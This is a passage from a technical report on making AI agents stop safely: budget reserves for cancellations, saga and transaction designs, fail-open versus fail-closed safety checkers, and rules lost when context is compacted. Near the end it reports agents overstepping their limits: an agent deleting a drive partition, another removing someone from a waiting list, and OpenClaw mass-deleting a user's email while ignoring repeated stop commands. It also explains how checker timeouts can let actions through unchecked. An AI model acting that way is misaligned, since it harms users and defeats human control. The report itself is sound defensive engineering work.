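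Like the rule that the alarm must be on at the end, "book the whole trip or nothing" is not prefix-closed, meaning that a run that would satisfy it can violate it if stopped partway. A policy checker that judges one call at a time therefore can't enforce it. The scaffold can instead reserve enough budget to finish or undo the bookings, or delay committing any booking until all of them are ready.

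### What a stopped run leaves behind

Agent frameworks can usually stop an agent, but stopping it doesn't reverse what it has done. *Airlock* (2026) compares their built-in controls. Cancelling a run in LangGraph stops the process doing the work, but a tool call may already have started. A rollback restores only LangGraph's own record of the run. OpenAI's Agents SDK has a turn limit and a cancel command, but cancelling doesn't interrupt tools that run synchronously.

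Restoring the agent's records without reversing its actions can make things worse. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that requests a new cloud credential and fails before recording its identifier. The rollback returns the agent to the point before the request, so it requests another. The first credential still works, but the agent has no record of it and can't revoke it.

### A catalogue of runs that stopped too late

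*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) documents 63 confirmed incidents in which agents overspent. The sample comes from 21 open-source projects with at least 1,000 GitHub stars that either offered a budget setting or had an issue title about overspending. Khan searched their issue trackers for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", and kept 110 of 167 candidate reports. These were the 63 confirmed incidents, 28 gaps that maintainers acknowledged, 14 feature requests and 5 borderline cases.

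Khan sorted all 110 reports by cause:

| Cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 |
| Missing or wrong cost figures | 22 |
| Growing context | 13 |
| Growing storage | 13 |
| No budget feature, or a broken one | 12 |
| Several agents spending at once | 11 |
| Provider settings silently dropped | 6 |
| Images and other media | 6 |

These counts are rough. A second rater agreed with Khan only moderately on the causes (Cohen's κ of 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed much more on whether a report was a fixed bug, an unfixed bug, a maintainer's comment or a feature request (κ of 0.84). The 63 comes from a separate sorting that the raters didn't score.

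The largest reported loss was about $2,150. One Claude Code user spent $235 in four days because of a compaction loop. In another project, a component that monitored the agent used up to 2 million tokens in a single call. Khan found no case in which anyone prevented an overrun before a user had paid for it, but a prevented overrun would rarely lead to a bug report. We also can't tell from the catalogue how common overruns are, because Khan chose projects partly for having them. Khan chose a second sample by popularity alone, and 12 of its 20 projects had at least one qualifying report.

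All of these runs went on too long. A working limit would have ended them sooner, but possibly between two related actions, and few frameworks seem to handle that case well. Khan quotes a maintainer of OpenAI's Agents SDK on what happens after a run reaches the turn limit: "We don't have anything amazing here right now".

### Three places to enforce a limit

Khan divides the remedies into three layers. In the software layer, a program adds up the spending and halts the agent when the total crosses a threshold. In the transport layer, a payment gateway between the agent and the provider rejects requests once the agent's wallet is empty. In the compile-time layer, a compiler can reject code that mishandles the budget before the code runs.

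Khan compared five existing setups with Khan's own library on a retry loop with a 2-cent cap. All five exceeded the cap in 30 out of 30 runs, and the library never did. Three of the five limited only the number of steps or turns, which is a poor measure of cost. In a related test with a cap of about half a cent, a setup that limited only steps or turns spent nearly 14 times the cap. The other two tracked spending but checked it after each call, so they always allowed one call too many. Khan's library estimates the cost before each call and refuses the call if it might exceed the cap. The 30 runs were nearly identical because the model's temperature was zero, but the library also stayed under its cap in 160 runs that varied more.

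The library is written in Rust, a language whose compiler tracks which part of a program owns each value. Spending from a budget consumes it and returns a new one with the remainder. To delegate, the program splits the budget into two smaller ones, which also consumes the original. Code that copies a budget, or uses one after splitting it, won't compile.

This prevents a common mistake when several agents share a budget. In Khan's test, three agents shared 60 units (a unit is a thousandth of a cent), and each call was estimated at 31 units but cost 23. In a Python version without a lock, all three agents checked the balance before any of them had recorded its spending, so all three calls went ahead. The total of 69 units exceeded the cap in all 30 runs. With a correct lock, one agent ran and the other two had to stop. The Rust version gave each agent 20 units, less than the estimate, so none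 of them ran. When the total budget was 100 units, the Rust version gave each agent 33 and all three finished.

The library enforces the money limit at run time, because the compiler can't determine what a call will cost. It subtracts a cautious estimate from the budget before each call and refunds the difference afterwards. For a single agent, a four-line Python counter with the same estimates worked just as well. The default estimate is about six times the actual cost on average. The limit applies to the spending that the provider reports, so when Khan simulated a provider that reported half the true cost, 666 of 1,000 sessions went over the limit.

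Other systems divide budgets at run time. *Agent Contracts* (2026) requires that the budgets of subordinate agents never add up to more than their parent's, and this held in all 50 trials. In one trial, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the system halted it. The paper counts this as a success for enforcement, but a 40% overrun could easily use up the budget reserved for cancelling a flight. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) extends budget splitting to agents that may lose contact with each other and to external actions with uncertain outcomes.

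Even a perfect spending limit only prevents overspending. If the library refuses the hotel call because the budget is too low, the customer still has a flight but no room. Splitting the budget between agents can make this worse because the flight agent may have nothing left to cancel its booking while the hotel agent has plenty. It's safer for the parent agent to keep the money for cancellations.

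### Keeping enough budget to reach safety

In *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), each run declares a ceiling of W seconds and reserves the last r of them for the agent to write down what it has done, so that a later run can continue from there. No attempt at the task may start or continue past W − r. The agent's total working time, including the reserve, never exceeds W. However, the independent check on its work isn't subject to the ceiling, and by default it may take another W seconds.

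A written note is useful, but it doesn't cancel a flight. A reserve can pay for that too, and the rule for sizing it takes only a few lines to derive. Call a state safe if it would be acceptable for the run to stop there. Let B be the remaining budget, c(a) the most that step a can cost, and h(s) the most it can cost to reach a safe state from state s by the best available route, forwards or backwards. A step can turn out in several ways, so let Post(s, a) be the set of states it might lead to. The scaffold should begin step a only if

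B ≥ c(a) + max { h(s′) : s′ ∈ Post(s, a) }.

The run starts in a safe state, where h is zero. Each step that passes the test leaves at least B − c(a), which is enough for the route to safety from whichever state the step leads to. When no useful step passes, the scaffold follows that route with the remaining budget. The same argument applies to token-counting decoders, where the route is the shortest valid ending. If the run has several limits, the test has to hold for each of them.

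Suppose the trip consists of a flight, a hotel and a car, and the safe states are having all three booked or none. Each booking costs up to 20 cents in model and tool fees, and each cancellation up to 10. The agent has 60 cents left. Booking the flight turns out to cost 15 cents, and booking the hotel 18.

| Next step | Cents left | Most the step can cost | Most it can cost to reach safety afterwards | Total needed | Decision |
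|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book the flight | 60 | 20 | 10 | 30 | begin |
| Book the hotel | 45 | 20 | 20 | 40 | begin |
| Book the car | 27 | 20 | 20 | 40 | don't begin |

If the car booking succeeds, the trip is complete and nothing needs to be cancelled. But if no cars are available, the agent has to cancel the flight and the hotel, which costs up to 20 cents in total. With only 27 cents left, the scaffold cancels both straight away. Without the rule, it would have tried to book the car, since 27 is more than 20. If that attempt had cost 20 cents and failed, the remaining 7 cents wouldn't have covered even one cancellation.

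This cautious rule throws away two good bookings here because the third might fail. The scaffold can avoid this by checking that the budget covers the whole group before making the first booking. A developer who budgets only for three successful bookings would set the limit at 60 cents. Three bookings and two cancellations can cost up to 80 cents, so the scaffold wouldn't start with that budget.

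*From Trace to Fix* (2026) describes a run that needed such a reserve. An agent working on a programming task had twelve units to spend on checks and repairs. It made eight checks, found two faults, and repaired both, which left no budget to test either repair. The final score was zero. If a check costs one unit and a repair two, which fits the total, the rule would have allowed only one repair but left enough budget to test it.

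The reserve can be smaller if the model doesn't have to do the cancelling. The scaffold can save the exact cancellation call along with each booking and run the saved calls itself when the budget gets low. That takes some time but no tokens, and it works even if the context window is full. The turn limit shouldn't apply to these calls.

### When the worst case is unknown

The rule needs an upper bound on the cost of each step, but a model's response may not have one. Khan warns that providers may bill for reasoning tokens that the output limit doesn't cap, and that reasoning can take 5 to 50 times as many tokens as the visible answer. Some providers offer a separate cap on reasoning, which restores the upper bound. At $15 per million tokens, reasoning capped at 1,024 tokens adds at most about 1.5 cents to a call.

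Time is easier to bound, because the scaffold can stop waiting. That may leave the outcome of a tool call unknown, so h must also cover finding out what happened. The scaffold also has to enforce the limit while a step is running. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that their own system checked elapsed time only between attempts, and a run with a limit of 120 seconds spent over 300 on a single attempt. Fixing this exposed a second mistake, which nobody had noticed because the limit had never stopped anything. Of their 69 ready-made tasks, 65 allowed 60 seconds for up to ten attempts, although a typical turn by a real agent took 48 seconds and the slowest took 271. They recommend asking, for every declared limit, which test would fail if someone deleted the code that enforces it.

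If a step can't be capped, the agent can often take it while the run is still in a safe state. Comparing flights and hotels may need a lot of open-ended reasoning, but the agent can do all of it before booking anything. The bookings then need only short calls that use a predictable amount of the budget.

Estimating the worst case from past runs gives a weaker guarantee. If 1% of steps exceed the estimate and steps are independent, a group of ten has about a 10% chance of containing at least one such step. A developer who must rely on estimates can keep the money for cancellations in a separate budget that ordinary steps can't touch. An expensive step may then push model fees a few cents over the total limit, but the cancellations still go ahead, which is usually better than leaving a trip half booked.

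### Sagas

Cancelling the bookings one by one is a form of saga, a pattern that the database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem published in 1987. A saga breaks a long transaction into smaller actions T₁ to Tₙ, and each action that may need reversing has a compensation Cᵢ, a later action that reverses or offsets it. The saga should end in one of two ways:

T₁ T₂ … Tₙ, or T₁ … Tⱼ Cⱼ … C₁.

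A run that stops after T₁ has neither completed the saga nor compensated for T₁. The saga's guarantee therefore depends on something continuing to run until the last compensation is done. In the reserve rule, h is the total budget that the outstanding compensations would use in the worst case, including retries. Compensations need idempotency keys as much as the original actions do.

*POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that adapt this pattern to agents. SagaLLM works out the compensations when it plans the workflow and runs them in reverse order after a failure. STRATUS keeps a stack of executed actions and has a separate Undo Agent revert them. SagaLLM's compensations are easier to budget for because they exist before the first action. If an agent does the undoing, the reserve also has to cover that agent's tokens. Either approach is better than having no rollback, which is the norm in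 research on long-running agents. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

### Holding effects back until the group is complete

Compensation repairs damage. A transaction can also delay effects, so that a run which stops early has less to repair. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that combines compensation with delay. The system sits between the agent and its tools and treats each action according to whether it can be delayed and whether it can be undone.

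When the agent books a trip, Atomix makes the refundable reservations immediately and records how to cancel them. It delays changes that can wait, such as writes to a local file. The confirmation email can't be undone, so Atomix keeps it behind a gate and reports to the agent that the email is queued. Atomix also records every resource that the agent reads or may change.

Once all the calls in the group have returned, the scaffold seals the transaction. After that, any attempt to add another read or action causes Atomix to abort the transaction.

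A sealed transaction may still have to wait for other agents. Each transaction has a number, called an epoch, that gives its place in the order. Each resource has a frontier, which the scaffold raises to e only when every transaction with a number below e that touches the resource has finished. If R(T) is the set of resources that transaction T read or may change, and e(T) is its epoch, T may commit only when

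frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every r ∈ R(T).

Suppose transaction 5 cancels a customer's order and transaction 6 changes the delivery address on the same order. Transaction 6 can't commit until transaction 5 has finished. If transaction 6 read the order before the cancellation, that information is out of date, so Atomix aborts transaction 6 and retries it with the new state. Transactions on other orders don't have to wait.

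When the trip's transaction commits, Atomix sends the email and treats the reservations as final. If the transaction aborts, Atomix discards the email and cancels the reservations in reverse order. So if a budget runs out before the commit, the email has not been sent, but there may be reservations to cancel. Atomix can cancel them without the model, provided that Atomix itself is still running. If the limit kills the whole process, something has to restart it and finish the cancellations. The prototype runs in a single process, and its only tests of crash recovery concern duplicate actions.

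### How Atomix did when tools failed

Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix on a customer service benchmark with GPT-4.1. They made tool calls fail at random, either before the action, after it but before the reply, or through a timeout or duplicate delivery. A run counted as a clean success only if it completed the task without leftover or duplicate effects. When 30% of calls failed, Atomix had clean successes in 17 of 30 tasks (57%). Restoring a saved state and replaying the steps had 16 of 30. Six other methods, including sagas, had rates of 0% to 7%. With no injected faults, Atomix's rate was 60%, though on only ten tasks.

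Atomix and replay differed in a second test, which included 500 emails that the system should not have sent because the transaction later failed. Atomix sent none of them, replay sent 200, and the saga sent 400. Two simpler methods that also held emails until the end sent none either, so the delay seems to matter more than the rest of Atomix's design. All of the methods delivered all 500 legitimate emails. When the researchers deliberately mislabeled the email, Atomix sent 300 of the 500 bad ones, so the guarantee depends on someone classifying the tools correctly.

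A third test combined faults, emails and four agents competing for two orders. At the higher fault rate, 65% of Atomix's runs were clean, and three other methods came within three percentage points. These faults affected individual calls, and the system could still recover from them. None of the tests ended a whole run at a budget limit, so they don't show how often Atomix would leave reservations behind when that happens.

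*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes an agent's local changes in a separate copy and holds every outward action in an outbox until it has checked the whole task. The researchers tested it on 45 workflows in which the problem emerged only across several steps, such as an agent summarising a log that contains a secret and then preparing to post the summary. Cordon stopped all 45 before they took effect, while existing defences stopped 14. The tests covered rule violations, but the outbox should also help when a run hits its budget, because a run that ends before Cordon releases the outbox hasn't sent anything.

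Delaying an action works only if the agent can continue without its real result. An agent can queue a confirmation email and carry on, but it can't plan a trip around a flight that may sell out before the booking leaves the outbox, so Atomix makes reservations immediately. Ray's point about payments, that a delayed action has to be as good as an immediate one, also applies here.

### What "Agentic Transaction" adds

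In *Agentic Transaction*, Sun, Wang and Li (2026) apply the idea to everything an agent does during a task, including its reasoning. They define an agentic transaction as a finite sequence of steps, each consisting of the model's context, the action it takes and the feedback it gets. The transaction commits only if the result meets the task's conditions. Otherwise, the system rolls back the transaction's effects or compensates for them.

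A saga undoes completed actions when a later one fails. Sun and colleagues' data analysis system mostly discards bad work before accepting it. The agent explores the data, runs code and checks the result. If the check fails, the system discards the file changes and the record of the attempt, and the agent tries again, up to twice.

On KramaBench, a set of 104 data analysis tasks, this system scored 74.6% with the model Qwen3.5, compared with 64.0% for Claude Code running the same model. With GLM-5.2, the scores were 77.4% and 74.2%, and the cost was five times as high. On the benchmark's environmental tasks, keeping failed attempts in the files and the agent's memory lowered the score from 90.0% to 78.3%. A half-finished step can therefore do harm even if it affects nothing outside the agent's workspace, because the agent builds on it.

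These scores are for completed tasks, and the researchers didn't cut any runs off. The definition covers a whole task, but the system commits after each cycle of exploring, running and checking. If the budget runs out after six of ten cycles, the results of those six remain. That is fine for an analysis, because checked intermediate results are useful. For the trip, the system could check and commit the flight, then run out of budget before booking the hotel, unless the developer put all the bookings in one cycle.

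### Actions that nobody can take back

Some actions can't be delayed for long or undone, such as telling a customer that a trip is booked. Others are discovered to be permanent only after the agent has taken them. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes an agent that removed another member from a waiting list while exploring a booking system. When asked to undo this, it couldn't give the person their place back. In another case, Google's coding agent Antigravity deleted the user's entire drive partition while clearing a project's cache. The command bypassed the recycle bin, so there was nothing to restore from.

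Once the agent has emailed the customer that the trip is booked, cancelling everything no longer leads to a safe state, because the customer may have acted on the email. The agent can then reach a safe state only by completing the bookings, so it should send the email last, when all the bookings are final and h is zero. If an irreversible action would leave the run with no reliable route to a safe state, h is infinite and the reserve rule forbids the action, however large the budget.

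Two irreversible actions in the same group are harder to handle, because only one of them can go last. Suppose an agent has to email a buyer and a seller that a sale is final. Atomix would hold both emails until the commit, then send them one at a time. If the second keeps failing, Atomix stops after a limited number of retries and records which email went out. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that no software layer above the tools can prevent this. The services themselves would have to support it, for example by first confirming that they can carry out the action and then waiting for a final go-ahead. Ordinary email servers don't offer that, so the agent should reserve enough of its budget to tell a person which email wasn't sent.

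## Safety checks that run out of time or room

Policy checkers have deadlines and limits on input length, and those that use formal logic can't settle some questions in time. A check that hits one of these limits gives no verdict, so whether the action runs depends on the scaffold's default. If the default is to block, an agent can't cancel a flight even when it has enough budget left to do so.

When a safety check doesn't finish, the scaffold can block the action (fail closed), allow it (fail open), or hold it and ask a person. If it asks a person, it still needs a default in case they don't answer. The scaffold can also fall back on a simpler check or a different action that the developer already knows to be safe.

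When a safety check runs out of time or room, the log should record that it returned no verdict, whatever the scaffold does next. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) proposes a separate "unevaluated" status for these cases. Counting them as compliant overstates the agent's reliability, and counting them as violations understates it.

### How a check ends without a verdict

The checker may be slow or offline. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering*, as of October 2024, a request to an Azure OpenAI model still completed, but without filtering, if the filter couldn't finish in time. The response had an ordinary success code, so developers had to look for an error message in one of its fields to detect the missing check. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which screens prompts to coding agents for confidential data, instead blocks the prompt if its classifier takes longer than ten seconds or returns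 invalid JSON. If an output limit cuts off the classifier's verdict, the JSON is usually invalid, so the prompt is blocked.

Checkers that use a language model or a smaller text classifier also have a maximum input length. Suppose a classifier reads at most 512 tokens and the agent fetches a web page of 10,000. If the checker drops everything after the first 512 tokens, it may approve the page with about 95% of it unread, and the verdict won't show this. The scaffold therefore has to compare the input's length with the limit and, if the page is too long, either treat it as unchecked or split it into pieces and check each one.

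The pieces should overlap, because a harmful instruction split across a boundary may look harmless in both halves. With an overlap of 128 tokens, any passage of up to 128 tokens appears whole in at least one piece. The page then needs 26 pieces. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces, and the errors are independent, it will flag about 23% of harmless pages of this length. If 0.1% of calls time out, about 2.6% of pages will lack at least one verdict. Splitting also can't catch a problem that depends on passages too far apart to fit in one piece.

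Other checkers translate the rule and the action into logic and pass them to a solver, a program that works out whether a set of conditions can all hold at once. The checker asks for a counterexample, a situation in which the action would break the rule:

∃z: P(z) ∧ ¬Q(z).

Here z stands for the details of the situation, P for what the checker knows about the current state and the proposed action, and Q for the rule. The solver returns "unsat" if no counterexample exists, which means the action complies. It returns "sat" if it finds a counterexample and "unknown" if it runs out of time.

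An "unknown" result is not evidence of a violation. *Quokka* (2025), a study of program verification, manually examined 50 timeouts and found some where the property was both true and trivial. AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* describes a similar outcome, TOO_COMPLEX, for input the service can't analyse within its latency limits. Its example is a long answer containing hundreds of connected claims about employee benefits. A scaffold could split such an answer and check the parts. *LLM2Cert* (2026), which verifies mathematical certificates, gives its solvers 30 seconds, then passes unresolved questions to an agent that tries to write a formal proof. This fallback is sensible for offline work but probably too slow for an agent waiting to act.

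A developer can easily choose the default for "unknown" by accident. A checker that blocks on "sat" and allows everything else fails open, while one that allows on "unsat" and blocks everything else fails closed. The two programs may differ by a single line, and they behave identically in every test where the solver finishes.

Accidents of this kind seem to be common. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 496 places where 40 popular open-source agents call a language model, and compared the checks in the code with the checks each call needs. In 30 of the agents, some code responded to a bad or missing reply by using a default or treating the failure as a normal result. This accounted for 44% of the cases in which the code directly conflicted with the expected check. One coding agent had an optional policy check that treated most kinds of failure as permission.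 Two later guards would have blocked the action if the check had reported an error, but they received an approval instead.

Most of these flaws were of little use to an attacker. Weng and colleagues counted 146 and judged 23 of them technically exploitable. The missing check would have hindered the attack in only one of those 23.

### One unanswered check in a thousand

Suppose one check in 1,000 times out, independently of the others. The chance of at least one unanswered check in a run of n actions is

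1 − 0.999ⁿ,

which is about 63% for a run of 1,000 actions. The average number of unanswered checks in such a run is exactly one. If the scaffold fails open, the agent takes one unchecked action per run on average.

Most of those actions will be harmless. If 1% of the actions an agent proposes break a rule, a run contains ten attempted violations, and failing open lets roughly one through every 100 runs. A developer might accept that rate for a shopping assistant, but the calculation assumes that timeouts are unrelated to what the agent is attempting. Long and complicated inputs are more likely to exceed a limit, and attackers have an incentive to look for inputs that make the check fail.

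At the same timeout rate, a system that fails closed blocks about one action per run, nearly always a legitimate one. Repeating the check would prevent most of these blocks if timeouts were independent, because two in a row would happen once in a million actions, or in about 0.1% of runs. After a timeout, repeating a check is also usually safer than repeating a tool call, because most checks only read data.

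In practice, timeouts tend to cluster, because a slow database delays every check that depends on it. Suppose one run in 100 coincides with an outage and loses 100 checks in a row. The average is still one lost check per run, but 99 runs lose none and the other makes a tenth of its decisions without a checker. Retries do little for that run unless they continue until the outage ends.

### What failing closed costs

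In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested how a slow database connection affects Oathpost, Shaw's own checker, which saves a record of each decision to a database before it answers. In normal operation, Oathpost answered every request, in a median of 32 milliseconds. Shaw then delayed traffic between the checker and the database by 50 milliseconds in each direction for 20 seconds. Over five runs, 1,242 of the 1,415 requests from fail-closed roles (88%) got no decision.

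Such a small delay had such a large effect because Oathpost makes at least four round trips to the database for each decision and holds a lock throughout, so other decisions for the same customer have to wait. With 100 milliseconds added to every round trip, it can record at most 2.5 decisions per second, and 30 requests per second were arriving. These figures come from one laptop, and other designs will have different bottlenecks. But any checker with a queue can probably fail this way, working well until requests arrive faster than it can handle them and then missing nearly every deadline.

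In a separate test with 17,810 tool calls, Shaw killed the database, the checker or a cache partway through some of the runs. No call from a fail-closed role ran without a recorded approval. When the database went down, the client refused 199 of 2,183 fail-closed calls. All calls from fail-open roles ran, and the client saved a marker for each one that went ahead without a decision. Oathpost fails open by default, so developers who want the stronger guarantee have to turn on failing closed.

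A checker may also finish after the client has stopped waiting. In Shaw's main tests, 3.6% of decisions arrived after the client's two-second deadline. With a fail-closed role, a late approval appears in the log for a call that never ran. With a fail-open role, a refusal can arrive after the action it was meant to prevent. Shaw suggests sending the deadline with each request so that the checker can reject expired ones, but does not test this.

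The argument for failing closed is strongest when the harm is permanent. *PolicyGuard* blocks on every error because a leaked secret can't be taken back, whereas a wrongly blocked prompt only inconveniences a developer. Failing closed also leaves an attacker little to gain from overloading the checker, apart from stopping the agent.

Blocking an agent's actions whenever a safety check can't finish makes the agent less available, because any fault in the checker stops the agent too. This includes bugs in the check itself, which is why Reddy and colleagues let a call proceed when one of their gates crashes. People may also switch off a check that keeps blocking legitimate work, though it's unclear how often this happens.

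Failing closed can also leave a task half done. If an agent has booked a flight and the checker then stops responding, the agent cannot book the hotel or cancel the flight. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a control system for robots that fails closed by default, and acknowledges that this may cause failures in time-critical work.

### A different default for each level of risk

When a safety check times out, a scaffold can block dangerous actions (fail closed) and allow the rest (fail open). *The Alignment Flywheel* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) proposes such a policy for systems in which a separate component scores each proposed action for safety. If the score doesn't arrive in time, the system blocks high-risk actions, such as irreversible operations and the use of privileged tools, and opens a priority audit case. It may allow lower-risk actions, but it must log them and refer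 them for review. After repeated timeouts, a circuit breaker puts the whole system into a degraded mode.

If 5% of actions are high-risk, timeouts block a high-risk action only once in every 20 runs of 1,000 actions on average. When a check on a low-risk action times out, the action goes ahead. This is much less disruptive than failing closed on every action, provided that the risk labels are right. The scaffold also needs the label before the check times out, so the label should come from something fast and local, such as a fixed list of tools, rather than from the checker that may be unavailable.

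If the degraded mode allows all low-risk actions for an hour, many small actions, such as 500 small refunds, may add up to something serious. A cap on the number of unchecked actions would limit this.

This graded policy is a proposal. Malomgré and Simoens built a prototype and ran two demonstrations, but these tested how the system corrects and updates its safety scores, not how it handles timeouts.

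### Making the check fast enough

Timeouts are less of a problem if checks are quick. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, writes the time for one step of an agent as

ℓ_step = ℓ_model + ℓ_before + ℓ_tool + ℓ_during + ℓ_after.

An agent's action can involve a model call, a check before the action, the tool call, monitoring during the tool call and a check afterwards. Besanson estimates that a call to a strong model takes tens of seconds and a tool call takes from under a second to several seconds. A check that compares an amount with a cap takes at most a few milliseconds, and one that looks something up takes tens of milliseconds. The recommended rule is that a check should take no longer than a tool call, and never as long as a model call.

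This rules out asking another language model whether an action is acceptable. Besanson objects that a second model call doubles the time per step and brings back the unpredictability that the check was supposed to limit. The objection about time is weaker than the one about unpredictability, because a small model that returns one word can be much faster than the agent's own model. A model used as a checker can give different answers to the same question, and its own output limit and context window add more ways for the check to end without a verdict.

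Some rules require a judgement about language, such as whether an email reveals a trade secret. Besanson proposes distilling that judgement into a deterministic classifier or rule. This makes the verdict repeatable but not necessarily correct, and a text classifier still has a maximum input length. A reasonable compromise is to apply fast rules where they suffice and use a model only for the remaining cases, with blocking as the default.

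None of these times are measurements. Besanson simulated an agent placing 1,000 purchase orders, but assumed that the full set of checks took 21 milliseconds per step.

Asking a person takes far longer, and the wait depends on how busy the reviewers are. Besanson models the review process as a queue. In the simulation, two reviewers take six minutes per case on average and are busy 42% of the time, which gives an average wait of about 1.3 minutes. If they were busy 90% of the time, the same formula would give about 26 minutes. Making the agent ask more often can therefore make every answer late. Besanson also warns that too many requests make reviewers less careful.

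If no reviewer can answer before the deadline, the scaffold should deny the action. In Besanson's example, the system denies a purchase of €50,000 or more after ten minutes without a decision. But the model compares that deadline only with the wait for a reviewer and leaves out the time the review takes. If review times average six minutes and follow the exponential distribution that the model assumes, 19% of these purchases would be denied even if a reviewer were always free immediately.

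### When stopping is unsafe

A problem with all the options so far is that blocking an action can leave things worse. For example, the building agent switches off the alarm, repairs the device, and then asks permission to switch the alarm back on. If the safety check on that request times out and the scaffold fails closed, the building stays unprotected.

Control engineers face this problem in machines that can't safely stop wherever they are, such as aircraft. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes one solution, the Simplex architecture. A high-performance controller normally runs the machine, with a high-assurance controller as a backup. A decision module monitors the machine's state and the proposed actions. It switches to the backup if an action might be unsafe, and can switch back once the machine is safe and stable.

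The backup only has to be simple enough to verify and able to maintain or restore safety, according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026). It doesn't need to be good at the original job, so a backup for a delivery drone could just land it.

The module has to switch while the backup can still cope. Let R be the set of states from which the backup is certain to keep the system safe, and let Post(s, a) again be the set of states that action a might lead to from state s. The module allows a only if

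Post(s, a) ⊆ R.

If the system starts in R, every allowed action keeps it there. When a check returns no verdict, the module switches to the backup, which works from any state in R. A missing verdict is therefore no more dangerous than a refusal. If the system keeps changing while a check runs, Post must also include anything that could happen before the next check's deadline. The budget reserve for cancelling a trip works the same way, except that it preserves money instead of physical room to manoeuvre.

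This argument doesn't depend on how the main controller makes its choices. *ADMITBench* (2026) points to a version called Black-Box Simplex for controllers whose internals are unavailable, and in practice a language model is much like such a controller. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) says developers should be able to replace the model without redoing the safety argument, but warns that one widely used way of certifying such systems doesn't allow this.

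Applying Simplex to language model agents remains an open problem, according to *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026). One difficulty is predicting which states an agent can reach. An engineer can use physics to work out roughly where a drone can be in two seconds, but a developer has no comparable model for an agent that works through email and other companies' websites. The developer therefore often can't list the states in Post, let alone prove that they are all in R.

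### What an agent's backup could be

The gate in *AuthGuard-R* (2026) rejects a robot's ordinary actions whenever the check fails, but it can authorise a few emergency actions in advance. These include stopping, releasing dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position and asking a person for help. A separate policy sets narrow conditions for each. For software agents, *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) describes a "safe-halt path", in which the agent leaves the equipment alone, gives a short explanation and alerts a human.

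A safe halt is enough if nothing is in progress. Otherwise, the backup has to fit the task:

| Situation when the check fails | Possible backup action | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Some files in a project edited, others not | Restore the last complete version | A saved copy that the agent can't alter |
| Alarm off during a repair | Stop the repair and switch the alarm on | A fixed command that works without the checker |
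| Flight booked, hotel not booked | Cancel the flight | A refundable ticket and a saved cancellation call |
| Patient reporting urgent symptoms in a chat | Transfer the chat to a clinician | A clinician on duty |
| Confidential file sent to the wrong person | None that undoes the harm | A person who can limit the damage |

The backup must not depend on whatever has just failed. If switching the alarm on requires approval from the same checker, the agent has no backup when that checker fails. The checker can avoid this by approving an action and its reversal together. When it approves a flight booking, for example, it can also approve cancelling that booking, so the scaffold still has permission to cancel if the checker goes offline a minute later. The permission should cover only that one cancellation, because an attacker could exploit a general right to cancel bookings without a check.

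A check on the confidential file works only if it happens before the agent sends the file, so it should fail closed. So should the check on any action that would leave the agent somewhere unsafe to stop and without a backup. If the building's alarm has no fixed command for switching it back on, the scaffold should get approval for all three actions before the agent switches the alarm off. An early approval can become outdated, for instance if someone starts work on the alarm's wiring during the repair, so a person should still be within reach.

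## How rules are lost when the agent's history is summarised

A safety check can finish in time and still allow a forbidden action if the rule is no longer in the text the checker reads. A rule can also disappear from the text the model reads. The usual cause is compaction, which replaces an agent's older history with a shorter version. The agent keeps running after compaction, but may do so without some of the rules it started with.

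### From a full history to a short summary

Scaffolds usually compact the agent's history once it fills 90% to 95% of the context window, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026). Some do it much earlier, because models tend to use information less well as the context grows. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's advice to compact at 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some kinds of work.

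The scaffold sends the history to a model, often the agent's own, and asks for a summary. It then starts a new context with the system message (the developer's standing instructions), the summary and a request to continue. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that nothing the summary left out reaches the model again.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, found that summaries of 100,000-token agent histories were on average 182 times shorter than the histories themselves. Longer histories did not produce much longer summaries. The open model gpt-oss-120b summarised 10,000 tokens of history in 672 tokens, and 100,000 tokens in 857. The summary can therefore hold a smaller share of the history the longer an agent has worked.

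Summarisers choose what to keep based on what the agent needs for its task. In its default prompt, Anthropic asks for whatever would help the model make further progress, such as the current state and next steps. A rule like "never open the valve" is neither part of the current state nor a next step if nobody has mentioned the valve recently. Salle and colleagues suggest that rules disappear because an agent can continue its task without them, though it may then do the task wrongly.

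The summariser also has to predict which details will matter, because the agent hasn't taken its next steps yet. In the coding and web browsing tests in *Slipstream*, omissions accounted for about 90% of compaction failures. Omissions are hard to notice because a summary that leaves out a rule is still coherent and contradicts nothing. If the summary omits the agent's progress, the agent can often recover it by rereading its files, but it can't recover a rule this way if the user only typed it into the conversation.

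### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, reported that OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant agent, had started mass-deleting her email. In posts quoted by Willison (2026), Yue says she had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she says the agent lost the instruction in the process.

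A screenshot shows Yue telling the agent three times within three minutes to stop, while it kept issuing commands. One command came with a comment about trashing everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a keep list. Yue couldn't stop the agent by phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

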